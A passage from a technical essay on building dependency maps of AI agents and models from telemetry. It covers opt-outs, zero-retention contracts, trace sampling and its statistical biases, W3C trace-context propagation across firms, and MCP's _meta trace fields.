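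Sometimes a third party makes the choice. nm-vllm's *Environment Variables* shows that the company Neural Magic fixed the opt-out setting at "true" in its modified version of vLLM, so nobody who ran that version appeared in vLLM's statistics, whatever they would have chosen. The way software is deployed can also determine whether it is counted. According to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*, the company's model server, Text Generation Inference, reports usage only when it runs inside a Docker container (a packaged environment for software), so a firm that runs the same server and model outside Docker is not counted.

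Users who are missing from one tool's data often can't be found in another's, because some tools respect a shared setting, `DO_NOT_TRACK`. It turns off reports from vLLM, telemetry from GitHub's command-line tool (GitHub, 2026), and satisfaction surveys in Claude Code. A developer who sets it once for a whole machine is missing from all three sources.

Even a firm that wants complete traces can miss part of its own activity. Administrators can turn on Claude Code's export for every employee through a managed settings file, but a file on a laptop doesn't affect sessions that run in the cloud. A script that supplies login details to the collector can also fail, and the collector then receives nothing from that session until the script works again.

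### What survives a zero-retention contract?

Providers of hosted models keep prompts and replies for a time, partly to detect abuse. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and the standard period for commercial customers of Claude Code is also 30 days. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store a request's content after processing it. OpenAI has to approve each customer for this. Anthropic offers it for Claude Code to qualified enterprise accounts, and its staff have to enable it separately for each organization.

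These contracts cover content, so providers can still keep a good deal of other data. OpenAI distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes account information, usage statistics and billing information. Anthropic's *API and data retention* exempts Claude Code's usage statistics from zero retention if metrics logging is on. A provider that prices models differently also needs to know which model a customer used and for how many tokens.

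If the company in the Oslo example had a zero-retention contract, the provider would still have a record of the edge from the company to the hosted model, possibly as a monthly token total instead of two separate calls. It would not keep the text of the second call, which was its only evidence that the company also depended on a booking tool.

Some content can remain. When a customer asks for replies in a fixed format, Anthropic caches a description of the format that can include the customer's tool definitions, for up to 24 hours. Anthropic keeps files that a customer uploads for repeated use until the customer deletes them. If Anthropic flags a Claude Code session for breaking its rules, it may keep the session's inputs and outputs for up to two years.

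Zero retention is also hard to combine with agents that the provider runs. OpenAI's agents endpoint isn't eligible for zero retention, and it keeps an agent's state until someone deletes it. Anthropic keeps session transcripts from its Managed Agents service until the customer deletes them. A customer that insists on zero retention has to run the agent itself and call the provider only for the model. The provider then sees a series of model requests and may have no record of the agent as a whole.

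These contracts no longer cover every model. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required customers who use the company's most capable models to accept 30 days of retention, even if they have zero retention for everything else. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. The rule applies on every platform that offers the models, but data from Amazon Bedrock stay with Amazon, and data from Google's platform stay with Google.

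OpenAI is trying to avoid such a requirement. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for dangerous patterns across several interactions while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. That may be enough for OpenAI to enforce its rules, but it would add nothing to a dependency map.

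### Opting out as survey non-response

Survey researchers have a similar problem when people don't return a questionnaire. The answers they receive can still represent everyone if the people who didn't respond would have answered in much the same way. If those people would have answered differently, collecting more answers from the willing group won't make the results representative.

For telemetry, let *r* be the share of all calls that appear in the data. Let *p*<sub>in</sub> be the share of those calls that go to a certain model, and *p*<sub>out</sub> the share among the missing calls. The error in the model's measured share is then

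(1 − *r*) × (*p*<sub>in</sub> − *p*<sub>out</sub>).

Missing calls cause no error in estimates made from telemetry if they resemble the recorded calls. Otherwise, the error grows with the number of missing calls and with how much they differ from the recorded ones.

Suppose 900 small firms each make 100 calls a day and send 70% of them to model A. Another 100 large firms each make 10,000 calls a day and send 30% of them to model A. All the small firms report their usage, but 90 of the large ones opt out.

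| | All firms | Firms that report |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,000 | 910 |
| Calls per day | 1,090,000 | 190,000 |
| Calls to model A | 363,000 | 93,000 |
| Model A's share | 33% | 49% |

The 9% of firms that have opted out of telemetry make 83% of the calls. In the remaining data, Model A appears to handle about half of all calls, but it actually handles a third.

A statistician could correct for this by counting each of the ten large firms that report as ten firms. The correction works perfectly here because I made those ten identical to the ninety that don't report. It also requires knowing which reports come from large firms. vLLM's reports include the number of GPUs on a machine, but that is only a rough clue to the size of the company renting it.

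Real customers who opt out probably differ from the rest, partly because of regulation and geography. Anthropic offers American healthcare customers the agreement they need for handling patient data, but for Claude Code with an ordinary API key, the agreement applies only if the organization has zero retention. (Other arrangements are available on enterprise plans.) OpenAI customers who want their data stored in a region outside the United States must first get approval for controls that limit what OpenAI keeps in its abuse logs. A collection of retained prompts would therefore contain too few hospitals and too few foreign companies that care where their data are stored.

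Large organizations also have more ways to keep their usage out of the data, since they can negotiate contracts and buy through cloud companies. GitHub's change to Copilot training exempts business and enterprise plans. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for university code only under business or enterprise licenses that the university manages. Its staff's work would therefore be mostly absent from a dataset of individual users' prompts, even if none of them objected to sharing.

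Privacy-minded users who set `DO_NOT_TRACK` are plausibly more likely than others to run models on their own machines. If so, their absence from the data would make self-hosting look rarer than it is.

Anthropic's retention requirement for its most capable models creates the same problem directly. Suppose a firm sends half its calls to Fable, which requires retention, and half to an older model under zero retention. In the retained prompts, the firm would seem to use only Fable. Giving large firms or hospitals more weight wouldn't fix this, because whether a call is missing depends on which model received it. Billing records would, since they cover both halves.

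A map built from operators' traces, however, could easily overrepresent large firms, because they are probably more likely than hobbyists to pay for an observability service and turn on tracing for their own use. Some gaps depend on details that have little to do with the kind of user, such as whether someone started a model server inside a container. These gaps reduce the amount of data without necessarily distorting it much.

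The size of the bias depends on how many people opt out, which makers can't easily measure. vLLM and CrewAI explain in their documentation how to opt out, but give no opt-out rates there. A user who opts out before first launching the software sends no data, so the maker can't distinguish that person from someone who never installed it. Download counts are too rough to show how many such users there are.

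Providers of hosted models know which accounts have zero retention and how many tokens each account buys, so they could calculate the exact share of usage whose content is missing. They would need to publish it by tokens as well as by accounts.

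## What does trace sampling discard?

A firm can trace everything its agents do and still keep only one trace in a hundred. Which traces it keeps matters as much to a mapmaker as how many. (Engineers call a trace "sampled" when the software keeps it, though some use the word the other way round.)

Operators sample mostly to save money. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* suggests considering it at about 1,000 traces per second or more, and advises against it for systems that produce only tens of small traces per second. Recording also slows the service a little, which matters when users are waiting for an answer. Google's engineers found sampling necessary for this reason when they built Dapper, the company's internal tracing system. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) reports that one request in thousands was enough for many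 common uses of the data. Even at that rate, a busy service supplies enough typical requests for an engineer to find out why web search is slow, but a dependency map also needs the untypical ones.

Somebody usually has to turn sampling on. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* page for the Ruby language gives the default as keeping 100% of traces.

### Choosing at the start

Head sampling settles whether to keep a trace when its first span begins. In the Oslo trip it would work like this:

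1. The travel agent's software creates a trace ID. The last 56 bits of the ID are random and form a number *R* between 0 and 2<sup>56</sup> − 1.
2. The company has chosen a sampling probability *p*. The software converts it into a threshold, *T* = (1 − *p*) × 2<sup>56</sup>.
3. If *R* ≥ *T*, the software records the trace. Otherwise it records nothing.
4. The travel agent sends the trace ID and the outcome with each call it makes. In the `traceparent` header, the last two digits are normally `01` if the caller recorded the request and `00` if it didn't. This is the sampled flag.
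5. The booking firm's software reads the flag. If it uses a "parent-based" sampler, it does whatever the caller did.

At *p* = 1%, the threshold is 99% of the way up the range, so one random ID in a hundred reaches it. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* gives this calculation. W3C's *Trace Context* (2019), a draft from the web's main standards body, defines the flag as a recommendation that a receiver may have good reasons to ignore.

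OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends the parent-based sampler for most deployments because it prevents traces that only some services recorded. OpenTelemetry's default sampler is also parent-based. Suppose the company, a customer of the booking firm, keeps only 1% of its traces to stay within budget, and the booking firm accepts the company's trace context and uses the default sampler. The booking firm's software will then follow the company's sampling flag and drop the traces for 99% of these trips, including its own agent's calls to the open-weight model, which no other party could have recorded.

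The same can happen inside one company. If a busy website starts the traces and keeps 1% of them, a downstream agent inherits that rate, even if the team that runs the agent wanted to keep every run.

### Choosing at the end

At the start of a request, nobody knows whether it will fail. An operator who wants to keep all the failures therefore needs tail sampling, in which the services record everything and a collector picks traces afterwards. pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), the manual for OpenTelemetry's version, describes the procedure:

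1. The collector groups incoming spans by trace ID and holds them in memory.
2. It waits, by default for 30 seconds.
3. It checks the trace against the operator's policies. One policy might keep traces that contain an error, another those that took longer than five seconds, and a third 10% of all traces at random.
4. It keeps the trace if at least one policy selects it and no "drop" policy applies. Otherwise it deletes the spans.

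All the spans of a trace have to reach the same collector. The company and the booking firm send theirs to different collectors, so each would apply its own policies to its part of the trip. The company might keep its part because its hosted model was slow, while the booking firm deleted the other part because nothing had gone wrong there.

Thirty seconds is long enough for most web requests but not for an agent that works for two hours. Tracing software normally sends a span when the operation ends, so the agent's own `invoke_agent` span arrives last. The collector applies its decision to later spans for as long as it keeps the trace in memory. By default it keeps 50,000 traces, so at 1,000 new traces per second it drops each one after about 50 seconds. After that, it treats further spans from the same run as a new trace and applies the policies again, unless the operator has set up a cache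 of past decisions.

A policy that keeps errors could therefore delete the first hour of a run and keep the ten minutes in which a tool failed. If the `invoke_agent` span is in a deleted part, readers can no longer tell which agent made the remaining model calls. Random selection avoids this problem because it depends only on the trace ID, so every part of a trace gets the same decision.

### Rare edges vanish first

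Suppose an operator keeps each trace with probability *p*, and a certain edge occurs in *n* separate traces. The chance of missing it in one trace is 1 − *p*. If the choices are independent, the chance of missing it in all of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Traces that contain the edge | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% |
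|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a sampling rate of 1%, an edge has to occur in about 300 traces to have a 95% chance of appearing in the data. Suppose the company calls its backup booking firm only when the main one is down, about five times a month. After a year, there is a 45% chance that the backup appears in the company's data. Someone planning for an outage would want this dependency on the map.

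The *n* in the formula counts traces, because sampling keeps or discards all the calls in a trace together. Ten Oslo trips contain thirty calls to the open-weight model, but the chance of seeing that edge is still about 10%. Treating the thirty calls as independent would give 26%. The difference is much larger for long agent runs. If an agent calls a tool a thousand times in one run and never uses it again, the chance of seeing the edge is 1%.

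It is also easier to detect an edge in a sample than to estimate how often it occurs. An edge that occurs in 1,000 traces will almost certainly appear in a 1% sample, but only in about ten traces, give or take three. Scaling up that count would give an estimate that is off by more than 30% about one time in four.

### Correct shares, missing suppliers

Sampling all traces at the same rate *p* doesn't favor any provider on average. An edge with true weight *w* has an expected count of *p* × *w* in the sample, so the expected counts are proportional to the true weights.

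A sample of traces can show the right proportions of calls and still leave out most of a firm's suppliers. Suppose a firm makes 100,000 calls a month to one model and 10 calls to each of 200 specialized tools, with every call in a separate trace. The tools account for 2,000 of 102,000 calls, or 2%. A 1% sample will contain about 1,000 model calls and 20 tool calls, which is again 2%. But those 20 calls will come from only about 19 tools, so about 181 of the firm's 201 suppliers will be missing. Most of the 19 will appear once, and scaling up by 100 will give each of those an estimated 100 calls instead of 10. The missing tools and the overestimated ones cancel out in the total, so the tools' combined share of calls doesn't reveal either error.

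Grafana's *Sampling*, a guide from an observability vendor, notes that sampled data gives an incomplete picture but still helps people understand service dependencies. That's a fair claim about busy dependencies. An engineer debugging a service usually doesn't need data on the rarely used ones, but a regulator looking for small suppliers that many firms share does.

### A path through three organizations

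Let the booking agent now call a third organization, a hotel chain with its own agent, and let all three organizations keep 1% of their traces. If each chooses independently, the chance that all three keep the same trip is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If they share one decision, it is one in a hundred. A million trips would leave these records:

| | Independent decisions | Shared decision |
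|---|---|---|
| Trips in each organization's data | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Trips that the company and the booking firm both kept | 100 | 10,000 |
| Trips that all three kept | 1 | 10,000 |

Storage costs the same in both columns. With independent sampling decisions, the mapmaker gets almost 30,000 trace fragments, which show many edges inside each organization but only one complete path from the travel agent to the hotel.

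Services can sample at different rates and still keep some traces complete, as long as they all compare their rates with the same random number. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a front end that keeps every trace, a storage service that keeps one in 10 and a cache that keeps one in 1,000. Any trace ID high enough for the cache is also high enough for the other two, so one trace in 1,000 is complete. If each service chose independently at the same rates, one in 10,000 would be complete.

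With this method, the three organizations don't have to obey each other's flags. If the trace ID passes unchanged from one to the next and each applies the same 1% rule to it, they will all keep the same trips. But OpenTelemetry's original specification didn't define exactly how to apply the rule, so software in different programming languages could make different sampling decisions for the same ID. The project therefore told users to rely on the rule only at the start of a trace. The newer specification defines which bits to use, but its status is still "Development", and organizations will probably run a mix of old and new versions for some time.

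### When the sample favors trouble

Tail sampling usually distorts shares, because its main purpose is to keep unusual traces. Suppose a company splits its work evenly between two models. Model A is slow or fails in 1% of traces, and model B in 10%. The company keeps every slow or failed trace and 1% of the others.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Slow or failed traces in the data | 1,000 | 10,000 |
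| Other traces in the data | 990 | 900 |
| Share of the data | 15% | 85% |

The company has more trouble with model B, so anyone who counted the traces would wrongly conclude that it relied mainly on that model. The bias can exaggerate the use of a large provider or a small one, depending on whose service is worse. It can also affect comparisons between agents and other software. A rule that keeps everything slower than five seconds would catch most long agent runs and few ordinary web requests, so agents would seem to do more of the company's work than they do.

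Statisticians have a standard correction, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It counts each item in a sample as 1/*π* items, where *π* is the probability that the item would end up in the sample. For an edge from *u* to *v*, the estimated weight is

*ŵ*(*u*, *v*) = Σ *n*<sub>t</sub>(*u*, *v*) / *π*<sub>t</sub>,

where the sum runs over the traces in the sample and *n*<sub>t</sub> is the number of calls in trace *t*, as before. Each trace contributes *n*<sub>t</sub>/*π*<sub>t</sub> with probability *π*<sub>t</sub> and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore *n*<sub>t</sub>, the true number of calls.

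In the example, a slow or failed trace has *π* = 1 and counts once, while any other trace has *π* = 0.01 and counts 100 times. This restores the even split between the models, with estimates of 1,000 + 990 × 100 = 100,000 traces for model A and 10,000 + 900 × 100 = 100,000 for model B.

The correction works only if the mapmaker knows the sampling probability *π* of every trace in the sample. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* shows how a trace can carry this information. The software records a threshold *T*, which anyone can use to calculate the "adjusted count", 2<sup>56</sup> / (2<sup>56</sup> − *T*), which equals 1/*π*. A trace sampled at 1% has an adjusted count of 100.

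Tail sampling makes it harder to know the probability that a trace was kept. If an operator caps the number of spans per second, that probability depends on how busy the system was at the time. OpenTelemetry's rules require software to erase the sampling threshold when it doesn't know the probability, which at least prevents people from using a wrong weight. According to OpenTelemetry, the tail sampler now has an optional feature that takes all the matching policies into account and writes the resulting threshold into the traces it keeps. A mapmaker whose data came from a collector without this feature would have to ask the operator which policies were in force, and when.

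Weighting also requires every trace to have a nonzero probability of being kept. An example policy in the tail sampler's manual keeps only traces with 2 to 20 spans. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a paper on finding faults in agent systems, puts a typical agent run at tens to a few hundred spans, with 64 in a representative run of a database assistant. If an operator used only the example policy, that run would have no chance of being kept, and weighting the remaining traces could not correct for its absence.

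Even when both conditions hold, the estimate for an edge with no sampled traces is zero. Weighting therefore can't add the 181 missing suppliers, though it can correct the shares.

### What production traces leave out

Sigelman and colleagues estimated that nearly every production process at Google supported tracing with Dapper, so coverage before sampling was close to complete. They couldn't measure the exact share because a process without tracing didn't appear in Dapper. Teams rarely switched tracing off, and every team that had done so had switched it back on after measuring how little it slowed their service. Delays were a bigger problem. Half of the data reached the central store within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% could take many hours. A collector that waited only 30 seconds would have had to decide which traces to keep without seeing those late spans.

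Meta's traces have more gaps. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) analyzed 6.5 million traces from one day of requests to Meta's microservices, the small programs that together make up a large application. Any service at Meta can have its own sampling rules, so a trace can start partway through a request, with no record of the services that handled it earlier. A branch can also end early because a service reached its limit or had no instrumentation. A long pause can split a trace, and the later part may never enter the analysis.

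Meta's tracing system infers some of the missing entries. If a caller recorded sending a message but the receiver recorded nothing, the system adds an entry for the receiver, sometimes without a name. The company in the Oslo example could infer an entry for the booking tool this way, but not for the booking agent or the open-weight model behind it, because it never messaged either.

Huye and colleagues mapped which services call which using logs that covered every deployed service, rather than traces. They warned that an earlier study of another company might not show the system's true scale, because it had counted services from sampled traces. Meta runs all of the services Huye and colleagues mapped and can set the rules for tracing them, so anyone building a map from the traces of many independent companies is in a much worse position.

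The traces Alibaba has released from its own microservices contain errors as well as gaps. DOCC Lab, a research group at Tufts University, reports that discarding every trace with an inconsistency leaves 58% of the 2021 dataset and 86% of the 2022 dataset. The group's repair method raises these figures to 84% and almost 99%. The inconsistencies may not come from sampling, but discarding faulty traces is itself a form of sampling, and it probably removes long traces more often than short ones. If each span had a 1% chance of being faulty, 91% of nine-span traces would be intact, compared with 53% of 64-span traces and 5% of 300-span traces, so discarding the faulty ones would remove most long agent runs.

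### Should anyone sample agents?

*Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability*, an article from MLflow, an open-source project for machine learning tools, advises developers not to sample when they trace agents or language models. Most firms would have little reason to sample anyway under OpenTelemetry's rule of thumb, which sets the threshold at 1,000 traces per second. A firm whose agents complete 10,000 runs a day starts about one trace every nine seconds.

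The traces are large, though. *Agent System Operations* (2026) argues that, unlike ordinary microservice traces, agent traces need to include the input and output text of every step, because the agent generates it as it runs. Storing the full text from hundreds of steps per run could easily become expensive, even with a modest number of runs. For a dependency map, it would be much better to delete the text and keep all the spans than to keep 1% of the traces in full.

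Nobody seems to have published figures on how many operators sample their agents' traces, or how many edges they lose by doing so. If most operators follow MLflow's advice or keep OpenTelemetry's default, sampling may remove far fewer edges from a map than switched-off telemetry does. Agents inside large web applications, where the sampling rate was chosen for millions of ordinary requests, are probably most at risk of losing traces.

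An operator who has to sample traces can still keep a record of which components call each other. Before deleting a trace, the collector could add its calls to a table that counts calls between each caller and callee. The table would be tiny, and it would include even a tool that an agent used only once. This works with tail sampling, where the collector receives every span, but not with head sampling, where the unselected spans are never created.

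An operator who deletes traces after counting tokens cannot correct the totals if the count later proves wrong. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) describes a system that builds a running summary from an agent's trace while the agent works. The system had to remove repeated usage records for the same message, which could otherwise inflate token counts by up to 3.49 times.

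## Why does a trace break when an agent calls another organization?

In the Oslo trip, the two firms' spans can join only if both firms keep the `traceparent` header during the travel agent's call to `book_trip`. Either firm may have good reasons to remove or replace it.

`traceparent` is a header, a short labelled line that software sends ahead of the content of a web request. W3C's *Trace Context publication history* shows that the 2019 draft defining it became a Recommendation, or finished standard, in February 2020. W3C republished the standard with editorial changes in November 2021.

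### Four fields and no names

For the call to `book_trip`, the header might look like this:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b3d24f6688e2f0419ad35bc7-3fa94c07d1e85b26-01
```

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The format of the rest of the header |
| Trace ID | `7c1e…5bc7` | A 16-byte number for the whole trip |
| Parent ID | `3fa9…5b26` | An 8-byte number for the span that made this call, here the client side of `book_trip` |
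| Flags | `01` | The caller may have recorded this request |

If either ID is invalid, for example because it is all zeros, the receiving software must ignore the header and start a new trace. A bug in one program can therefore break a trace.

Some older tracing systems can store only half of a trace ID. W3C recommends that they use the right-hand half, which here is `88e2f0419ad35bc7`. Comparing the two firms' databases by the full ID would then find no match, even though both contain the trip.

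The header doesn't identify the company, the travel agent or the model. W3C forbids tracing tools to put personal or sensitive information in it, and the IDs should be random. If the header arrives intact, the booking firm receives an ID that it can match with the company's records, but only if it has access to them.

Two other headers can carry more. Tracing tools use `tracestate` for data of their own, and each tool adds its entry on the left. If the company's tool is called `fjell` and the booking firm's is called `havn`, the next organization might receive this:

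```
tracestate: havn=82c1,fjell=3fa9
```

The entries in this list belong to tracing systems, not to the organizations that handled the request. Each entry name can appear only once, so a tool that handles the request twice overwrites its earlier entry. Two firms that use the same tool could therefore leave a single entry between them, unless the tool adds a customer ID to the name. The list can also hold at most 32 entries. When it gets too long, W3C advises removing very long entries first and then cutting from the right, where the oldest ones are. In a long chain of agents, the entry from the firm that started the work would be among the first removed.

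The third header, `baggage`, holds whatever the application's developers choose, such as `department=sales`. W3C's *Propagation format for distributed trace context* (2022) calls these "user-defined properties" of a request. Unlike the random IDs, these properties can include a name.

### Forwarded, stripped or replaced

If neither firm interferes with `traceparent`, the trip proceeds like this:

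1. The travel agent's software sends the header with its call to `book_trip`.
2. The booking firm's tool server creates a span with the same trace ID and records `3fa9…5b26` as its parent.
3. When the tool calls the booking agent, the server sends a new header. It keeps the trace ID but replaces the parent ID with the ID of its own span.
4. The booking agent does the same when it calls the open-weight model.

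All five of the booking firm's spans then have the company's trace ID, and anyone with both databases could rebuild the tree of nine.

If the company's software, or a firewall on the way, strips the header, the booking firm's server receives no `traceparent`. It then generates a new trace ID and records its first span without a parent. The nine spans form two trees, one of four and one of five. Nothing in the second tree shows that a header existed, so the booking firm might assume that its customer doesn't trace its agents.

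The booking firm can also receive the header and replace it with a new one, which engineers call restarting the trace. The two trees look the same as before, but the booking firm has seen the old ID and could have recorded it.

A trace can also omit an organization without looking broken. Proxies often forward `traceparent` unchanged, and a service that collects no traces may do the same. Suppose the booking firm records nothing and forwards the company's header, including the parent ID, when it contacts the hotel chain. The hotel chain's first span will then have the company's `book_trip` call as its parent. The trace will look complete, so a mapmaker would reasonably conclude that the hotel chain operates `book_trip`, and the booking firm won't appear on the map.

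This mistake is easier to catch when the intermediary changes the parent ID. Gcore's *traceparent header for troubleshooting* explains that the company's content delivery network, which relays web traffic through servers close to users, may change the parent ID but keeps the trace ID. If the mapmaker doesn't have Gcore's spans, the next span refers to a missing parent, which at least shows that there was something in between.

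### Why would anyone break a trace on purpose?

W3C requires tracing software that receives a `traceparent` header to send one with its own outgoing requests. But it allows a service to restart the trace to protect privacy, and asks tracing vendors to keep restarts to a minimum.

The trace ID creates a privacy problem because a receiver can use it to connect requests it would otherwise have treated as unrelated. Suppose the travel agent first asks the booking firm for prices without giving a name, and then books a room for a named employee. Both requests have the same trace ID, so the booking firm can work out who asked about the prices.

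W3C calls these concerns "theoretical rather than practical". That seems fair for the Oslo trip, since the booking firm already knows its customer. It's less convincing for an agent that calls thirty tools from thirty firms in one run. Each firm would receive the same trace ID, and any two that compared logs could tell that the same agent had asked one about a clinic and the other about a flight.

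This kind of matching makes trace IDs useful to a mapmaker, but it is also the privacy risk. The IETF draft *RESTCONF Trace Context Headers* (2025) would add trace headers to RESTCONF, a protocol for managing network equipment. It warns that unauthorized parties could use the headers to "infer a map of a managed network", and acknowledges that the headers' purpose is to reveal how operations connect.

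Cost is the other reason. If a public service continues every trace that arrives with the sampled flag set, outside callers can decide how much it records. Suppose the booking firm receives 1,000 requests per second and samples 1% of requests that have no trace header. If none had a header, it would keep 10 traces per second. If every caller set the flag, a sampler that follows the caller's decision would keep all 1,000, a hundred times as much data. Even a well-meaning customer that traces everything its agents do will set the flag on every call, and the booking firm will pay to store its part of each trace.

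W3C also warns that an attacker could forge trace IDs. Thousands of unrelated requests with the same ID would look like one enormous trace and make the monitoring data useless. For a dependency map, a few forged IDs could be worse than many missing ones, because forged IDs add edges that don't exist. Any firm that receives the Oslo trip's trace ID could attach it to a request of its own, which would then appear to be part of the trip.

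The makers of tracing tools mostly advise caution about exchanging trace context with outside services. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* suggests that developers consider ignoring or cleaning incoming context, and consider not sending their own, since internal IDs might reveal something about a firm's systems. *Application instrumentation recommendations*, from the observability vendor Splunk, says more firmly that services shouldn't accept incoming context from clients outside their trust boundary, which separates the systems a firm trusts from those it doesn't. Splunk suggests dropping the headers that carry the context at the firewall or configuring the software to ignore them.

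By default, a trace continues when an agent calls another organization. Splunk notes that OpenTelemetry-compliant instrumentation propagates both trace context and baggage unless somebody changes the settings. Traces are therefore most likely to break at firms that have considered whether to share this data.

Every firm on a trace's path also has to cooperate. Suppose half of all firms follow the cautious advice in both directions and the other half keep the default. A trace crosses from one firm to another only if both keep the default, which happens a quarter of the time. Adding the hotel chain as a third firm reduces that to one time in eight.

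How often traces break between organizations is unclear. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) states that traces "are often broken" because some part of the system loses the context or restarts the trace. It gives no figure, and its statement also covers breaks within a single firm.

Firms can trust some callers and not others. W3C suggests treating authenticated requests differently from anonymous ones and limiting how much any caller can cause a service to record. The booking firm's business customers presumably log in, so it could continue their traces, up to a limit, and restart everyone else's. This would preserve most of the links that matter commercially. But it takes more work than a firewall rule that deletes a header, and the firm doing the work gets little of the benefit.

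### One trace ID, two databases

Even if the header arrives and the booking firm continues the trace, each firm exports its spans to its own database. Searching the company's database for the trace ID therefore shows a tool call with no spans beneath it.

The booking firm, in turn, can't look up the parent of its top span or see the root span, `invoke_agent travel-agent`, where the trip began. It doesn't know which agent called, what the employee asked for or whether the trip was ever confirmed. Software that names or sorts traces by root span may also show the firm's five spans as an incomplete trace, which gives its engineers another reason to prefer starting a new trace.

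A shared ID helps when both firms want to investigate the same request. According to W3C, one reason for an outside service to respect the sampled flag is that the caller can then troubleshoot requests that both have recorded. When a booking fails, the company can send the trace ID to the booking firm's support staff, who can find the five spans immediately. But this depends on one firm asking and the other responding each time, whereas a map needs a standing arrangement to combine the records of thousands of firms.

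The standards under development don't provide a common format for sharing whole traces or fragments of them. Creating one is part of the mission of W3C's tracing group, whose charter says users can't assemble traces from different tools because there is no such format. But the two specifications the group plans to deliver before its charter ends in August 2027, a new version of Trace Context and the baggage specification, cover what travels with a request. OpenTelemetry's protocol already fills much of the technical gap, since many tools can send and receive spans in its format, but firms mostly lack a reason to share them.

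If the booking firm restarted the trace, it could also return its new ID with the itinerary, and the company could store that ID next to its own. The charter, from August 2025, still included a plan to carry trace context in responses. According to http.dev's *Traceresponse*, a reference page on web headers, the Trace Context editors removed the proposed response header from their draft that October and put the same fields into `Server-Timing`, an existing header for performance data. Hardly anyone had adopted the old header before its removal, and the separate specification for responses is still an early draft. For now, the company will normally not learn what happened to its trace ID.

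A map sometimes loses very little when the IDs don't match. If the company makes 100 bookings a day, they are about 14 minutes apart on average, so someone with both databases could usually match the two sets of records by time and customer account. At ten bookings a second this would fail, but the mapmaker could still count the calls from the company to the booking firm without matching them individually.

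The path beyond the booking firm is harder to recover. Suppose the firm uses its open-weight model for corporate customers and a hosted model for a tourist website. The totals would show that the company and the website both call the booking firm, and that the booking firm uses both models. Anyone tracing dependencies through that graph would wrongly conclude that the company also depends on the hosted model. Joining the traces would prevent this error, as would recording on each of the booking firm's spans which customer the request came from.

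### Links, names and trusted callers

A restarted trace can keep a reference to the old one. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes the span link, which connects one span to another without making it a child, and lists trust boundaries among its uses. The booking firm would create its own trace ID, decide for itself whether to record the trip, and store the company's trace ID and span ID as a link on its first span. Forged flags could no longer raise the firm's bill by making its sampler record more traces, and its engineers would get a trace that starts inside the firm.

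The mapmaker's program would also have to change. It moves from each span to its parent, so it would now stop at the booking firm's first span and need to follow the link from there. But not every link leads to a caller from another firm, because developers also use links for batch jobs, where one span processes items from many earlier requests.

Links don't solve the privacy problem, because the booking firm still holds the company's trace ID. The company also has no record of the new trace, so only someone with access to the booking firm's data can connect the two traces.

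OpenTelemetry's specification already includes links, but the instrumentation has to create them at the boundary. A change proposed in GitHub's *otelmux* would make the instrumentation for one Go library treat an incoming trace ID as a link instead of a parent. Until this is common, a firm that wants linked traces may have to write some of the code itself.

Baggage could supply the caller's name. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a service provider that puts information in baggage about the customer or access token responsible for a request. In the Oslo trip, the booking firm would look up the company's account when the call arrives, put the account number in baggage, and copy it onto the spans for its agent and its model. It could do this even after restarting the trace. The account number would be more trustworthy than a name in the caller's own baggage, because anyone can write any name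 there. But it would not identify the travel agent, because the company may have fifty agents on one account.

Baggage also tends to be passed on further than people expect. If the booking firm's software includes it in a request to the hotel chain, the chain learns which customer the booking firm is working for. OpenTelemetry therefore warns against putting sensitive information in it. W3C's charter listed the baggage specification as a Candidate Recommendation, one of the last stages before a finished standard, with completion expected in the second quarter of 2026.

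The remaining option is for the receiving firm to decide whose traces to continue, as in the policy for logged-in customers above. The three approaches protect and reveal different things:

| Approach | What the booking firm learns about the caller | Protection against forced recording | Can someone with both databases join the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trace with a link | A random ID | Yes | Yes, by following the link |
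| Customer's account in baggage | Which customer called | None by itself | By customer, but not by trip |
| Continue traces from trusted callers only | A random ID from a known customer | Yes, except from trusted callers | Yes for trusted callers, no for others |

A firm can combine them. A new trace with both a link and an account number would probably suit a mapmaker best, because it would preserve the path of each trip and identify the customer while the booking firm kept control of its costs. The records would still be in two databases.

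### When the call isn't an ordinary web request

Agents often reach tools through MCP, and an MCP message doesn't always travel over the web. An agent can start a tool's server on the same machine and exchange messages with it directly, in which case there are no HTTP headers to hold `traceparent`. Developers solved this by putting the trace context inside the message, in a field called `_meta`:

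```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_trip",
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90b3d24f6688e2f0419ad35bc7-3fa94c07d1e85b26-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol project added this practice to its documentation through a proposal, SEP-414, which is now final. The proposal specifies three names, `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, with the same formats as the W3C headers. Names in `_meta` normally need a prefix that shows who defined them, but SEP-414 makes an exception for these three. Otherwise one developer might write `traceparent` and another `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, and their programs would not recognize each other's traces.

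SEP-414 defines the names a program uses when it sends trace context. It doesn't require the travel agent to send any, or the booking firm to continue the trace, keep the spans or show them to anyone. The Python SDK creates no spans until the user configures it, so an agent built with it would normally have no trace ID to send.

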